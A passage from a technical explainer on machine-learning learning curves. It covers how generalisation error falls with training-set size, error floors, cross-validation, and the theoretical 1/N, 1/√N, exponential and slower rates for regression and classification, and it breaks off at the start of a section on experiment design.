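# Measuring how generalisation error falls with training-set size, and comparing the measured rate with the 1/N bound

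## What a learning curve measures

In machine learning, a learning curve is a graph of a method's error on new data against the number of examples in its training set. For most methods, the error falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the training set grows. Several theoretical results predict that the part of the error that more data can remove should shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, because the variance of estimates of a fixed set of parameters shrinks at that rate. An experimenter can test this prediction by training the same method on subsets of many sizes, estimating the error at each size, and measuring how fast it falls. Much of the difficulty is in specifying exactly which error and which curve the prediction applies to.

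### Risk and the expected curve

The setting is supervised learning. Each example pairs an input x (a patient's test results, say) with a correct output y (the diagnosis), and a learning algorithm turns a set of such pairs into a model that predicts y from x. A loss function L scores each prediction. In classification it is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; in regression it is usually the squared difference between the predicted and the true value. The risk of a model h is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution as the training data:

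R(h) = E[ L(y, h(x)) ]

Under the 0-or-1 loss this is the error rate. Many papers call the same quantity generalisation error or test error. Computing it exactly would require full knowledge of the distribution, so experiments estimate it from examples that the algorithm did not train on.

Risk belongs to one particular model, and the model depends on which examples happened to land in the training set. For this reason Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, separate two curves. An individual learning curve uses a single training set at each size N and plots the risk of the model that results. The expected learning curve averages the risk over all the training sets of size N that the distribution could have produced:

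A learning curve measures R(N) = E[ R(A(S)) ], the expected generalisation error of the model A(S) that algorithm A builds from a random training set S of N examples.

Two hospitals that each collect 200 records from the same population will get different individual curves but share the same expected curve. The expected curve averages over training sets and, if the algorithm makes random choices such as a neural network's starting weights, over those choices too. Viering and Loog reserve the term "learning curve" for the expected curve, which R(N) always denotes here. The error from a single training set can be far from R(N).

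The term "learning curve" is also often used for the training curve, which plots loss against the number of training steps, or of passes through the data, while the training set stays fixed. The shared name goes back to psychology, where Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885 counted the repetitions a person needs to memorise strings of nonsense syllables. His curves are closer to the training curve, since both measure the effect of going over the same material again. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, point out that however many steps the algorithm takes, it still has only N examples to work from. The end of a complete training curve therefore gives one point on a learning curve. The two can also have different shapes on the same problem. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, notes that gradient descent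 on a well-conditioned (strongly convex) loss approaches its minimum exponentially fast in the number of steps, whereas error as a function of N is usually a power law. Calling a learning curve exponential or a power law is therefore ambiguous unless the horizontal axis is specified.

### The formula and its floor

The usual description of the curve has three parameters:

R(N) = c + a·N^(−b)

Here c is the floor, the value the curve approaches as N grows without limit. The difference R(N) − c is the excess risk, the part that more data can remove. The exponent b sets how fast the excess risk shrinks, and the prefactor a sets its size. The 1/N prediction is that b = 1.

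Mohr and van Rijn call this model by a large margin the most prominent one for learning curves, but it is only an approximation. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) presents a database of curves for common classification methods on 265 datasets, and reports that about 14% of the curves departed significantly from the expected shape. In some of these, the error rose as the training set grew, and in others it barely changed and then dropped suddenly. No choice of positive a and b reproduces either pattern.

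The floor needs more care than the other two parameters because three different limits can set it.

The Bayes risk is the lowest risk that any predictor could reach. If two patients with identical test results can have different diagnoses, some error is unavoidable even for someone who knows the distribution perfectly.

A second limit is the class of models. The best straight line through curved data stays wrong however many points there are. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, call the gap between the risk of the best model in the class and the Bayes risk the approximation error, which does not depend on N. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, saw this kind of limit when they trained speech-recognition networks of different sizes on growing amounts of audio. A network with 1.7 million parameters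 stopped improving at around 170 hours, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while one with 87 million stayed close to the power-law trend for longer.

The last limit is the learning algorithm itself, which may never settle on the best model in its class. There is an example that one can work out exactly. Let the input x be a random number between 0 and 1, and let the label be positive with probability x. The best rule predicts "positive" whenever x exceeds one half, and its error rate is 1/4. Now take the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the closest training example. Viering and Loog give its expected curve, from earlier work by Peterson:

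R(N) = 1/3 + (3N + 5) / (2(N+1)(N+2)(N+3))

With a single example the error is 1/2, and with ten it is about 0.343. It then falls towards 1/3 and never reaches 1/4, the error of the best rule, because the method bases each prediction on one noisy label. The class of models does contain the best rule, since two well-placed training examples, one on each side of the midpoint, would make the method reproduce it exactly. For large N the gap between the error and 1/3 shrinks roughly as 1.5/N², which is faster than 1/N, so a steep learning curve can still level off at a poor error.

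The algorithm's settings can have the same effect. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, Ding (2026) fitted the three-parameter formula to learning curves from 18 tabular datasets. For regression, the error was scaled so that 1 corresponds to always predicting the average. Lasso, a linear method with a penalty that pushes its coefficients towards zero, had a median floor of 0.999. Ding used the same penalty strength throughout, and it was strong enough to reduce the coefficients to zero. Few Lasso curves fitted the formula well, so the figure reflects the penalty setting more than any property of the data.

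The Bayes risk is never above the best risk in the class, which is never above the risk the algorithm attains in the limit. The c in the formula is always the algorithm's limit, and the other two equal it only in favourable cases. Wrong labels in the test data can push the measured value higher. Novikov, and Jiao and colleagues, measure excess risk from the Bayes risk, whereas here we measure it from the floor. Under their definition, the excess risk of the nearest-neighbour method above would level off at 1/12, while under ours it goes to zero.

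### Reading the exponent

Subtract the floor and take logarithms, and the formula becomes

log(R(N) − c) = log a − b·log N

which is a straight line with slope −b when both axes are logarithmic. With the floor left in, the logarithm does not split up in this way and the line bends. As Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, point out, a straight-line relation between the raw error and the training size on such axes requires the floor to be zero.

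The local slope makes the bend visible. It is the exponent that one reads between two neighbouring training sizes N₁ and N₂, namely log(E₁/E₂) / log(N₂/N₁), where E₁ and E₂ are the errors at the two sizes. Take an invented curve with b exactly 1, a = 10 and a floor of 0.1, and compute the slope from each size to its double:

| N | Risk | Local slope of the risk | Local slope of the excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
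| 100 | 0.200 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.110 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.101 | 0.007 | 1 |

The excess risk keeps halving each time the training set doubles, while the raw risk seems to level off. A power-law fit that leaves out the floor will therefore give too small an exponent.

Multiplying the training-set size by k multiplies the excess risk by k^(−b), so halving the excess risk takes 2^(1/b) times as much data.

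| b | Excess risk removed by doubling the data | Data needed to halve the excess | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times | 10 times |
| 1/2 | 29% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 7% | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that theory typically gives an exponent of 1/2 or 1 for models with a fixed, finite number of parameters. Hestness and colleagues, who let their models grow with the data and fitted no floor to the loss, found exponents between 0.06 and 0.09 for the language models of 2017. At 0.066, the exponent for their word-level models, halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much text.

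### Cross-validation

An experimenter rarely has fresh data for every measurement and has to reuse one pool of M labelled examples. K-fold cross-validation splits the pool at random into K equal parts, or folds. The algorithm trains on all the folds but one, and the experimenter measures the resulting model's error on the fold left out. The experimenter repeats this until each fold has been left out once, and the average of the K errors is the cross-validation estimate. With M = 1,000 and K = 10, each model trains on 900 examples, so the average estimates the learning curve at N = 900. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) concludes from this smaller training size that cross-validation typically overstates the error of a model trained on the full pool.

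*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) proves that, for ordinary linear regression with Gaussian noise, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent, given the inputs, of the true error of the model fitted to those data. It is a better estimate of the average error over many training sets of the same size than of that model's error. This limits its use for someone about to deploy one specific model, but it suits the study of learning curves, which needs that average. Repeating the procedure at other training sizes gives further points on the expected curve.

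### Two rates that look alike

A test error is an estimate of the true risk. If a fixed classifier has risk p and is tested on T independent cases, the standard error of the measured error rate is √(p(1−p)/T). This falls as 1/√T, whatever the learning algorithm or training-set size. At a risk of 0.1, it is about 0.0095 for 1,000 cases and 0.003 for 10,000. Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, recall that no safety margin that shrinks faster than 1/√T is valid for the probability of a fixed event, unless the probability is 0 or 1. They prove that, for a broad family of algorithms, an upper bound on the risk computed from the N training examples can have a margin of the same order, 1/√N.

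The square-root rate describes how fast an estimate of the risk becomes more precise, not how fast the risk itself falls. The error of the nearest-neighbour method in the example above stays at 1/3, however precisely we measure it. The two rates are easy to confuse because 1/2 is also one of the values that theory gives for b. But the square-root rate comes from averaging random outcomes, while b depends on the learner and the problem.

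The faster excess risk falls with N, the faster the test set must grow to measure it with the same relative precision. On the invented curve from the table, the excess risk at N = 1,000 is 0.01. Measuring it to within a tenth of its value requires a standard error of 0.001, or roughly 98,000 independent test cases. At N = 10,000 the excess is 0.001, and the same relative precision requires about 9 million. When b = 1 and the floor is above zero, the number of test cases has to grow as the square of N. If the floor is zero, it need only grow in proportion to N, because the variance of a rare error shrinks along with the error rate.

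### Who uses learning curves

People who pay for data use learning curves to decide how much to collect. Ding inverts his fitted curves to find the training size at which each method would reach an error of 0.15, and marks the target as unreachable where the fitted error floor is at or above that value. An engineer can also stop adding data once the curve has flattened, or drop a method early because its curve is heading for a higher floor than another method's.

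Researchers need the learning curve to compare methods because the better method at one training-set size may be worse at another. Viering and Loog describe a study of logistic regression and decision trees on 36 datasets in which the two curves crossed on 15, usually with logistic regression ahead on small samples and the trees ahead on large ones. However, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained boosted decision trees and simple neural networks on 10,000 to about ten million rows in eight prediction tasks, and found that within each task the methods gained broadly similar amounts from more data.

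Theorists use measured exponents to test their accounts of learning. A mismatch can refute a theory's assumptions for the problem at hand, but a match is weaker evidence because the shape of a curve alone does not identify its cause. Novikov shows that power laws with the same exponent can arise from differences in how often situations occur, from differences among learners, or from the mathematical structure of the optimisation problem.

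## Which rate theory predicts, and when it is 1/N

Theory gives a 1/N rate for both least-squares regression and classification, but in different senses. For least-squares regression, it gives a formula for the learning curve itself. For classification, the best-known results are upper bounds, and the actual error can be far below them. If the measured error falls as N^-1.4, that would be evidence against a 1/N formula for the curve, but it would be consistent with a 1/N upper bound.

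### Least squares

Suppose each output is a weighted sum of d input features plus noise with variance σ², and the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero. Least squares estimates the d weights by minimising the squared error on the training set. The expected curve follows in three steps.

1. Write X for the table of N training inputs and ε for the list of N noise values. The estimated weights miss the true ones by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.
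2. This miss shifts the prediction for a new input. The expected square of the shift, averaged over the noise, is σ² times the trace of Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs.
3. For Gaussian inputs, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ over training sets is Σ⁻¹/(N − d − 1). The two covariance matrices cancel, and the trace of what remains is d.

The result holds for every N from d + 2 upwards:

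R(N) − σ² = σ²d / (N − d − 1)

The floor is σ², and the prefactor is σ²d. Σ cancels, so the features' correlations and units don't affect the error. When N is much larger than d, the excess is close to σ²d/N. At N = 2d it is about twice σ²d/N, so on logarithmic axes the curve is steeper than 1/N at first and straightens later.

Real inputs are rarely Gaussian. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that when the true relation is linear, no method has a smaller excess than least squares in the worst case over the true weights. That worst case is at least σ²d/(N − d + 1) for any distribution of the inputs. Gaussian inputs give σ²d/(N − d − 1), so they are almost the easiest possible. Under mild conditions on the inputs, the excess is still close to σ²d/N when N is much larger than d, even if the true relation is not linear.

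Those conditions exclude some ordinary datasets. If a yes/no feature is "yes" in 1% of records, a training set of 100 records has no "yes" with probability 0.37, and that feature's weight then cannot be estimated from the data. This can happen at any N, and the weight could be arbitrarily large, so the worst-case excess is infinite at every N.

Leaving out relevant features changes less than one might expect. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning (2024)* gives the exact risk when the outcome depends on many independent Gaussian features and the regression uses only p of them:

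R(N) = (σ² + ω²) · (1 + p/(N − p − 1))

Here ω² is the sum of the squared weights of the omitted features. These features act as extra noise, which raises the floor and the prefactor by the same factor and leaves the exponent at 1. The formula holds for N ≥ p + 2. The expected risk is infinite when N is within one of p and finite again for smaller N, so the full learning curve has a peak around N = p.

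### Maximum likelihood

A similar argument covers any model that assigns probabilities to outcomes and has a fixed number d of adjustable parameters. The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters with the lowest total log loss on the training set.

Near the best parameters, the expected log loss has the shape of a bowl. If the estimate misses by a vector Δ, the excess is about ½ΔᵀJΔ, where J is the matrix of second derivatives that describes how steeply the bowl curves. For large N, the miss is approximately Gaussian with covariance J⁻¹/N. The J in the excess cancels the J⁻¹ in the covariance, and each of the d directions contributes 1/(2N) on average:

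excess log loss ≈ d/(2N)

Amari and Murata worked out this learning curve in the early 1990s. The simplest example is estimating the mean of a Gaussian with known variance, where d = 1 and the excess is exactly 1/(2N). The rate also matches the least-squares rate, because for Gaussian noise the log loss is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant.

The argument needs a regular model, which Watanabe (2018), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, defines as one in which different parameters always give different distributions and the loss bowl curves upwards in every direction. The true distribution does not have to belong to the model. If it lies outside the model, the trace of IJ⁻¹ replaces d in the prefactor and the exponent stays the same. Here I is the covariance matrix of the loss gradient across examples. When the model is correct, I equals J and the trace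 is d.

Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all parameter values, weighted by their posterior probability. In a regular model its excess is also d/(2N). By Watanabe's formulas, predicting with a single parameter value drawn at random from the posterior doubles the excess to d/N.

All of these equalities are asymptotic. N times the excess approaches a constant as N grows, but this guarantees nothing at any particular N. The average over training sets may not be finite. With a coin, there is always some chance that all N training tosses come up heads. Maximum likelihood then gives tails a probability of zero, so the loss on the first tail is infinite. Logistic regression without a penalty has the same problem whenever a line separates the two training classes perfectly. Checking d/(2N) on a classifier therefore requires a small penalty or some other safeguard.

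### Models with redundant parameters

Statisticians call neural networks singular rather than regular, because many settings of their weights compute the same function. In a network whose output is a·b·x, for example, only the product ab matters. If the true product is zero, every point on the lines a = 0 and b = 0 is a perfect solution, so the minima of the loss form a cross rather than a single point.

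Watanabe proved that the excess log loss of Bayesian prediction in singular models is still proportional to 1/N. The prefactor is a number λ, the learning coefficient, which takes the place of d/2. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defines it by counting good parameters. Let K(w) be the excess log loss at parameter w, and let v(ε) be the share of the prior, the distribution over parameters before any data, for which K(w) is at most ε. For small ε,

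v(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

where C is a constant and m is a whole number. In a regular model, the parameters with K at most ε fill an ellipsoid with radius of order √ε, whose volume is of order ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. In the two-parameter example K behaves like a²b², and λ is 1/2 where counting parameters would suggest 1.

Watanabe's own definition of λ uses the function ζ(z) = ∫K(w)^z φ(w)dw, where φ is the prior density. This function becomes infinite at certain negative values of z, and λ is the distance from zero to the nearest of them. For K = a²b² with a and b spread evenly between −1 and 1, the integral is 1/(2z+1)², which becomes infinite at z = −1/2, so λ is again 1/2.

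The λ/N rate can be derived by considering a Bayesian who predicts the examples one at a time. After N examples, the parameters that still fit well are those with K below about 1/N, and they make up about N^(−λ) of the prior. The total excess loss is roughly minus the logarithm of that share, or λ·log N. The next prediction adds the increase in λ·log N from N to N + 1, which is about λ/N.

λ is never more than d/2, and it depends on the true distribution as well as on the model, so an experimenter who does not know the truth cannot predict the prefactor. The theorem also has conditions. The model must be able to represent the true distribution exactly, K must be a smooth function of a particular kind (analytic), and the prior must not vanish too quickly near the true parameters. Watanabe mentions a prior proportional to exp(−1/‖w‖²), with the truth at w = 0, as a case where the error may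 not be proportional to 1/N. Moreover, the result is about Bayesian averaging. According to Levine, it is an open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

### Classification when some classifier is perfect

Theories of classification error usually start with a class of classifiers, such as all straight-line boundaries. In the realisable case, some classifier in the class makes no errors, or the class at least contains classifiers with error rates arbitrarily close to zero. The learner can then pick any classifier that agrees with the whole training set, so the remaining error comes from classifiers that fit every training example by chance but make mistakes on new data.

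A classifier with error rate ε gets N random examples right with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). If the class has M classifiers, the chance that any classifier with an error rate above ε gets all N examples right is at most M·e^(−εN). This bound is small only when ε is well above (ln M)/N. Integrating the probability over ε gives an expected error of at most (ln M + 1)/N for a learner that picks a classifier with no training errors.

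The size of an infinite class can be measured by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension V, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. V is 1 for thresholds on a line ("positive if x is at least t") and 3 for straight-line boundaries in the plane. On N points, a class with VC dimension V can produce at most about N^V different labellings. Replacing M with that number gives an error bound of order V·(ln N)/N, which dates back to Blumer and colleagues in 1989.

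Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, describe later work on the logarithm. Some learners avoid it and reach V/N, as Hanneke showed in 2016, but they may have to output a classifier from outside the class. For learners that pick any classifier consistent with the data, the logarithm is sometimes unavoidable. For example, suppose each classifier labels exactly one of K equally likely points positive, but the correct label is always negative. Every classifier then has error 1/K, which approaches zero only as K grows. As long as some point is unseen, the classifier that labels it positive is consistent with the data, and an unlucky learner picks it. Seeing all K points takes about K·ln K draws, so if K is 2N/ln N, some point is almost certainly still unseen after N draws, and the error is (ln N)/(2N).

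No learner can achieve a better worst-case rate than V/N. A distribution can put probability 1/N on each of V − 1 rare points, which the class can label in any way, and the rest on one common point. After N draws, each rare point is still unseen with probability about 0.37. The learner can only guess the labels of unseen points and is wrong half the time on average, so its expected error is about 0.18·(V − 1)/N.

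### A ceiling over many curves

The distribution in that last argument changes with N. Each rare point has probability 0.001 at N = 1,000 and 0.0001 at N = 10,000. The distribution of a real data source does not depend on N. If there are ten rare points and each keeps probability 0.001, the error is 0.005 × 0.999^N, which is 0.0018 at N = 1,000 and 0.0000002 at N = 10,000. The worst-case error at N = 10,000 is still 0.00018. The error for the fixed distribution meets the worst-case 1/N curve once and then falls exponentially.

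Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, describe the worst-case rate as the upper envelope of the learning curves for all data distributions. An experiment follows one of these curves, because the experimenter trains on growing samples from the same distribution. To observe the envelope, the experimenter would have to repeat the measurement for many distributions and keep the largest error at each N.

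The classical bounds assume the worst-case distribution of inputs. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) point out in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning* that the bounds also assume the hardest true classifier in the class, and that many of them cover even a learner that always picks the worst classifier consistent with the data.

When learning a threshold on a line, the expected error depends on the learner. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, with the true threshold somewhere in the middle. The nearest training points on either side of the threshold are each about 1/N away on average. A learner that puts its threshold at the lowest positive example has an expected error of about 1/N. One that uses the midpoint between the two neighbours has about 1/(2N), and one that always picks the neighbour farther from the true threshold has about 1.5/N. The exponent is 1 in each case,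 but the prefactor varies by a factor of three.

### Label noise

When no classifier in the class is perfect, the worst-case excess error is of order √(V/N), because two classifiers can have nearly the same error rate and it takes many examples to tell them apart.

Suppose a class contains only two classifiers, "always positive" and "always negative", and each label is positive with probability ½ + δ regardless of the input. The learner picks the majority label in the training set, and a wrong choice gives it an excess error of 2δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the probability of a wrong choice is at most exp(−2Nδ²). The expected excess error is therefore at most 2δ·exp(−2Nδ²), which falls exponentially with N for any fixed δ. For a given N, this bound is largest at δ = 1/(2√N), where it is about 0.61/√N.

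| N | Bound for δ = 0.2 | Bound for δ = 0.05 | Largest bound over all δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.095 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.0007 | 0.019 |

The square-root rate is the envelope of these curves, and none of them follows it.

The rate also depends on the loss function. *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation (2009)* considers bounded losses and a finite class of M functions. The worst-case excess is of order (log M)/N if the loss curves enough, as the squared loss and the log loss do. It is of order √((log M)/N) for the 0-or-1 loss, the absolute loss and the hinge loss (a piecewise-linear substitute for the 0-or-1 loss). The log loss and error rate of the same classifier may therefore have different exponents.

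Even with the squared loss, the faster rate depends on the learner. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, note that any method that finally chooses one of the M functions has a worst-case excess risk of order √((log M)/N). To reach (log M)/N, the learner must average several functions. Under the squared loss, the risk of an average equals the average of the risks minus the variance among the functions' predictions. When the learner cannot tell which of two functions is better, their disagreement lowers the risk of the average enough to offset including the worse one.

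Between 1/√N and 1/N lies a range of rates that depend on how many inputs are close calls. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has a positive label. The Tsybakov noise condition requires that the share of inputs with |2η(x) − 1| at most t is no more than a constant times t^s. A large s means that few inputs have η near one half. Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, found the best possible worst-case exponent under this condition. In the simplest version of their setting, η is β times smooth (roughly, has β derivatives) and depends on d of the features, and the exponent is

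b = β(s + 1) / (d + β(s + 2))

With β = 2 and d = 2, b is 1/3 at s = 0, 1/2 at s = 1 and 0.82 at s = 8, and it approaches 1 as s grows. They also proved that neural networks trained with the hinge loss achieve this rate up to a logarithmic factor. As η becomes smoother, b approaches (s + 1)/(s + 2), which is 1/2 at s = 0 and approaches 1 as s grows.

These exponents also describe worst cases. The example from the previous section, where x is uniform between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x, has s = 1. On this one distribution, different learners have different rates:

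- Choosing the threshold with the fewest training errors places it within about N^(−1/3) of the best position, one half. The excess error is the square of that distance, so it falls as N^(−2/3).
- Fitting a straight line to labels coded 0 and 1, and predicting "positive" where the line exceeds one half, places the threshold within about 1/√N. The excess is about 1/(6N).
- The excess of the nearest-neighbour method falls as 1/N², though towards its higher floor of 1/3.

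The exponent is 2/3, 1 or 2 depending on the learner, even though the data and the 0-or-1 loss are the same. A prediction for a measured exponent must therefore specify the learner as well as the data.

### Smooth functions without a fixed formula

The 1/N results above all rely on a fixed limit on complexity, such as d or V. If the learner assumes only that the function is smooth, its model has to grow with the data, and the error falls more slowly than 1/N.

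Suppose the true function changes by at most a constant times the distance between two inputs. We can divide the space of d features into boxes of side h and predict the average output in each box. The function varies by up to about h within a box, which adds a squared error of order h². Each box holds about N·h^d examples, so the noise in its average adds about σ²/(N·h^d). Smaller boxes reduce the first error and increase the second. Their sum is smallest when h is of order N^(−1/(2+d)), which makes the excess error of order N^(−2/(2+d)).

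For a function with β derivatives, and a method that fits a polynomial in each box, the same balance gives a rate of N^(−2β/(2β+d)). No method has a better worst-case rate, which is a classical result in statistics. With β = 2, the exponent b is 0.8 for one feature, 0.29 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred. If the data lie close to a straight line, a linear model still has b = 1, whatever d is.

### Faster than 1/N

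Some error curves fall exponentially. Cover and Hart gave the standard example in 1967. Two classes are equally common and so far apart that any two points of the same class are closer to each other than to any point of the other class. The nearest-neighbour method then errs only if the training set contains no example of the new point's class, so its error is exactly 2^(−N), which no power law describes. With 20 examples the error is about one in a million.

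A finite class in the realisable case also has an exponential curve, by an argument from Bousquet and colleagues. Let ε be the smallest non-zero error rate of any classifier in the class. The chance that any imperfect classifier gets all N examples right is at most M(1 − ε)^N, and if none does, the error is zero. The earlier bound of (ln M + 1)/N also holds for this class, since it does not depend on ε.

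The nearest-neighbour curve with η(x) = x also approaches its floor faster than 1/N. The floor is 1/3 because, for large N, the nearest neighbour almost coincides with the new point x, so their labels disagree with probability 2x(1 − x), which averages 1/3. At finite N the neighbour is at some other point x′, which changes the error by (x′ − x)(1 − 2x) on average. The neighbour is equally likely to lie on either side, so these changes cancel except within about 1/N of the two ends, where neighbours tend to lie on the inner side. Each of these end strips has width of order 1/N, and the average shift there is also of order 1/N, so the excess error is of order 1/N². Working out the averages gives 3/(4N²) for each end.

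The cancellation helps less as the number of features, d, grows. Distances to the nearest neighbour shrink like N^(−1/d), so the corresponding excess error falls roughly like N^(−2/d), which is N^(−0.2) with ten features.

### Three rates for a fixed distribution

Bousquet and colleagues asked which rates are possible if the distribution stays fixed while N grows, as it does in an experiment. They call a class learnable at rate R if there is a single learning algorithm such that, for every realisable distribution, its expected error is at most C·R(cN) for all N. The only difference from the worst-case theory is that the constants C and c may depend on the distribution.

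"A Theory of Universal Learning" proves that every class with at least three classifiers either has a best possible rate of e^(−N) or 1/N, or requires arbitrarily slow rates. No class has a best rate of 1/√N or 1/N² in this setting.

A two-player game determines whether a class can have an exponential rate, e^(−N), or 1/N at best. One player names an input, and the other answers with a label. Some classifier in the class must agree with all the answers so far. If the first player can plan questions so that both labels always remain possible, however long the game lasts, the class has an infinite Littlestone tree and cannot have an exponential rate. Thresholds on the real line allow this, because there is always another number between the highest negative and the lowest positive. Thresholds on the whole numbers don't, because once some number x gets a positive label, the threshold is at x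 or below, which leaves only finitely many candidates. Both classes have VC dimension 1 and a worst-case rate of 1/N, but the best rate is 1/N for thresholds on the real line and exponential for thresholds on the whole numbers.

A second game separates classes with a 1/N rate from those with arbitrarily slow rates. The first player names one point, then two at once, then three, and so on, and every joint labelling must stay possible. If the game can go on forever, the class has an infinite VCL tree (named for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone). A class with finite VC dimension never has one, so its best rate is 1/N or faster.

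Bousquet and colleagues build an exponential learner from a winning strategy for the game. The strategy makes only finitely many mistakes on any realisable sequence of examples. The point at which the mistakes stop is random and can vary widely, so their algorithm runs the strategy on several separate batches of data and combines the results.

The theorem concerns the best guarantee that covers every distribution, so individual curves can have shapes other than its three. Many shapes can occur in a single class, as in Novikov's model of experience, where the learner memorises the right answer to each situation the first time it meets it and errs on anything new. If situation k has probability p_k, the expected error is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k)^N. With K equally likely situations this is (1 − 1/K)^N, an exponential. With power-law probabilities the curve is a power law with exponent b below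 1. If the probabilities are proportional to 1/(k·ln²k), the error falls only like 1/ln N. All these cases occur in the class of all possible functions, which belongs to the arbitrarily slow group. A measured exponent of 0.3 on noise-free data is therefore compatible with the theorem.

### Extensions since 2024

The best learners in that theory are impractical, and most practical methods are closer to empirical risk minimisation (choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors). Hanneke and Xu found that in the realisable case, the guaranteed rate for empirical risk minimisation is one of four: e^(−N), 1/N, (log N)/N or arbitrarily slow. Only finite classes get the exponential rate.

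Restricting a learner's possible answers can increase its error, as thresholds on the whole numbers show. Suppose every label is negative. A threshold just above the largest number seen so far fits the data, but it errs whenever a larger number is drawn. The chance that the next draw exceeds all N earlier ones is at most 1/(N + 1), and for some distributions it comes close to that bound for infinitely many N. A learner allowed to answer "always negative" would make no error.

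The rates are different when labels are noisy. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) shows that the excess error of empirical risk minimisation falls as e^(−N) for finite classes, as o(N^(−1/2)) for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slowly for classes of infinite VC dimension. The o(N^(−1/2)) rate means that for each fixed distribution, √N times the excess error goes to zero, but no particular faster rate, such as N^(−0.51), holds for every distribution. The worst-case rate is N^(−1/2) for both finite classes and infinite classes of finite VC dimension.

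Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, completed the noisy case for the best possible learner. They found four groups:

- Finite classes have rate e^(−N).
- Infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree have a rate just short of exponential, written e^(−o(N)).
- Classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree have rate o(N^(−1/2)).
- Classes with an infinite VCL tree require arbitrarily slow rates.

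The trees are the same as in the realisable case, so noise changes the rates without moving any infinite class to a different group. None of the guaranteed rates in this list is 1/N, but that rate can still occur on a particular distribution, as the straight-line fit above shows.

For squared-loss regression with a finite class, Høgsgaard and colleagues asked whether one method can have both the best worst-case rate, (log M)/N, and an exponential curve on every fixed problem. Empirical risk minimisation has the exponential curve but not the worst-case rate, while several well-known averaging methods have the worst-case rate but not the exponential curve. Among the methods they compared, only Q-aggregation has both. It chooses the weights of an average using the training error of the average and of its members. For infinite classes, they proved that a trade-off between the two is unavoidable.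 A method with an optimal bound may therefore have a slower measured curve than a method with a worse bound.

### The predictions side by side

In the table, "worst case" means that the distribution may change with N, so a measured curve can fall faster than the rate given. For an exact curve or an asymptotic equality, the measured exponent should match if the assumptions hold and N is large enough.

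| Setting | Predicted excess risk | Prefactor | Type of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, d Gaussian features, linear truth | σ²d/(N − d − 1), close to 1/N for large N | σ²d | Exact curve from N = d + 2 |
| Maximum likelihood, regular model, log loss | 1/N | d/2, or half the trace of IJ⁻¹ if the model is wrong | Asymptotic equality |
| Bayesian prediction, singular model, log loss | 1/N | λ, at most d/2 | Asymptotic equality |
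| Realisable classification, best learner | 1/N | Of order V | Worst case |
| Realisable classification, any consistent learner | (log N)/N, or 1/N for some classes | Of order V | Worst case |
| Classification with noisy labels, finite V | 1/√N | Of order √V | Worst case |
| Noisy labels under the Tsybakov condition, smooth η | N^(−b), with b = β(s+1)/(d + β(s+2)) | Depends on the constants in the assumptions | Worst case |
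| Best of M functions, squared loss, averaging allowed | 1/N | Of order log M | Worst case |
| Regression on a function with β derivatives | N^(−2β/(2β+d)) | Depends on σ² and the smoothness | Worst case |
| Nearest neighbour, two well-separated equal classes | 2^(−N) | 1 | Exact curve |
| Nearest neighbour, η(x) = x | 1/N² above a floor of 1/3 | 1.5 | Large-N form of an exact curve |
| Best learner, realisable, fixed distribution | e^(−N), 1/N or arbitrarily slow | Depends on the distribution | Guarantee for every distribution separately |
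| Best learner, noisy labels, fixed distribution | e^(−N), e^(−o(N)), o(N^(−1/2)) or arbitrarily slow | Depends on the distribution | Guarantee for every distribution separately |

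## Designing the experiment: training sizes, resampling and tuning

A learning-curve experiment trains one method many times at each of several training-set sizes and averages the test errors at each size. The experimenter makes most of the design choices before the first run, and several of them can change the measured exponent.

### Training sizes

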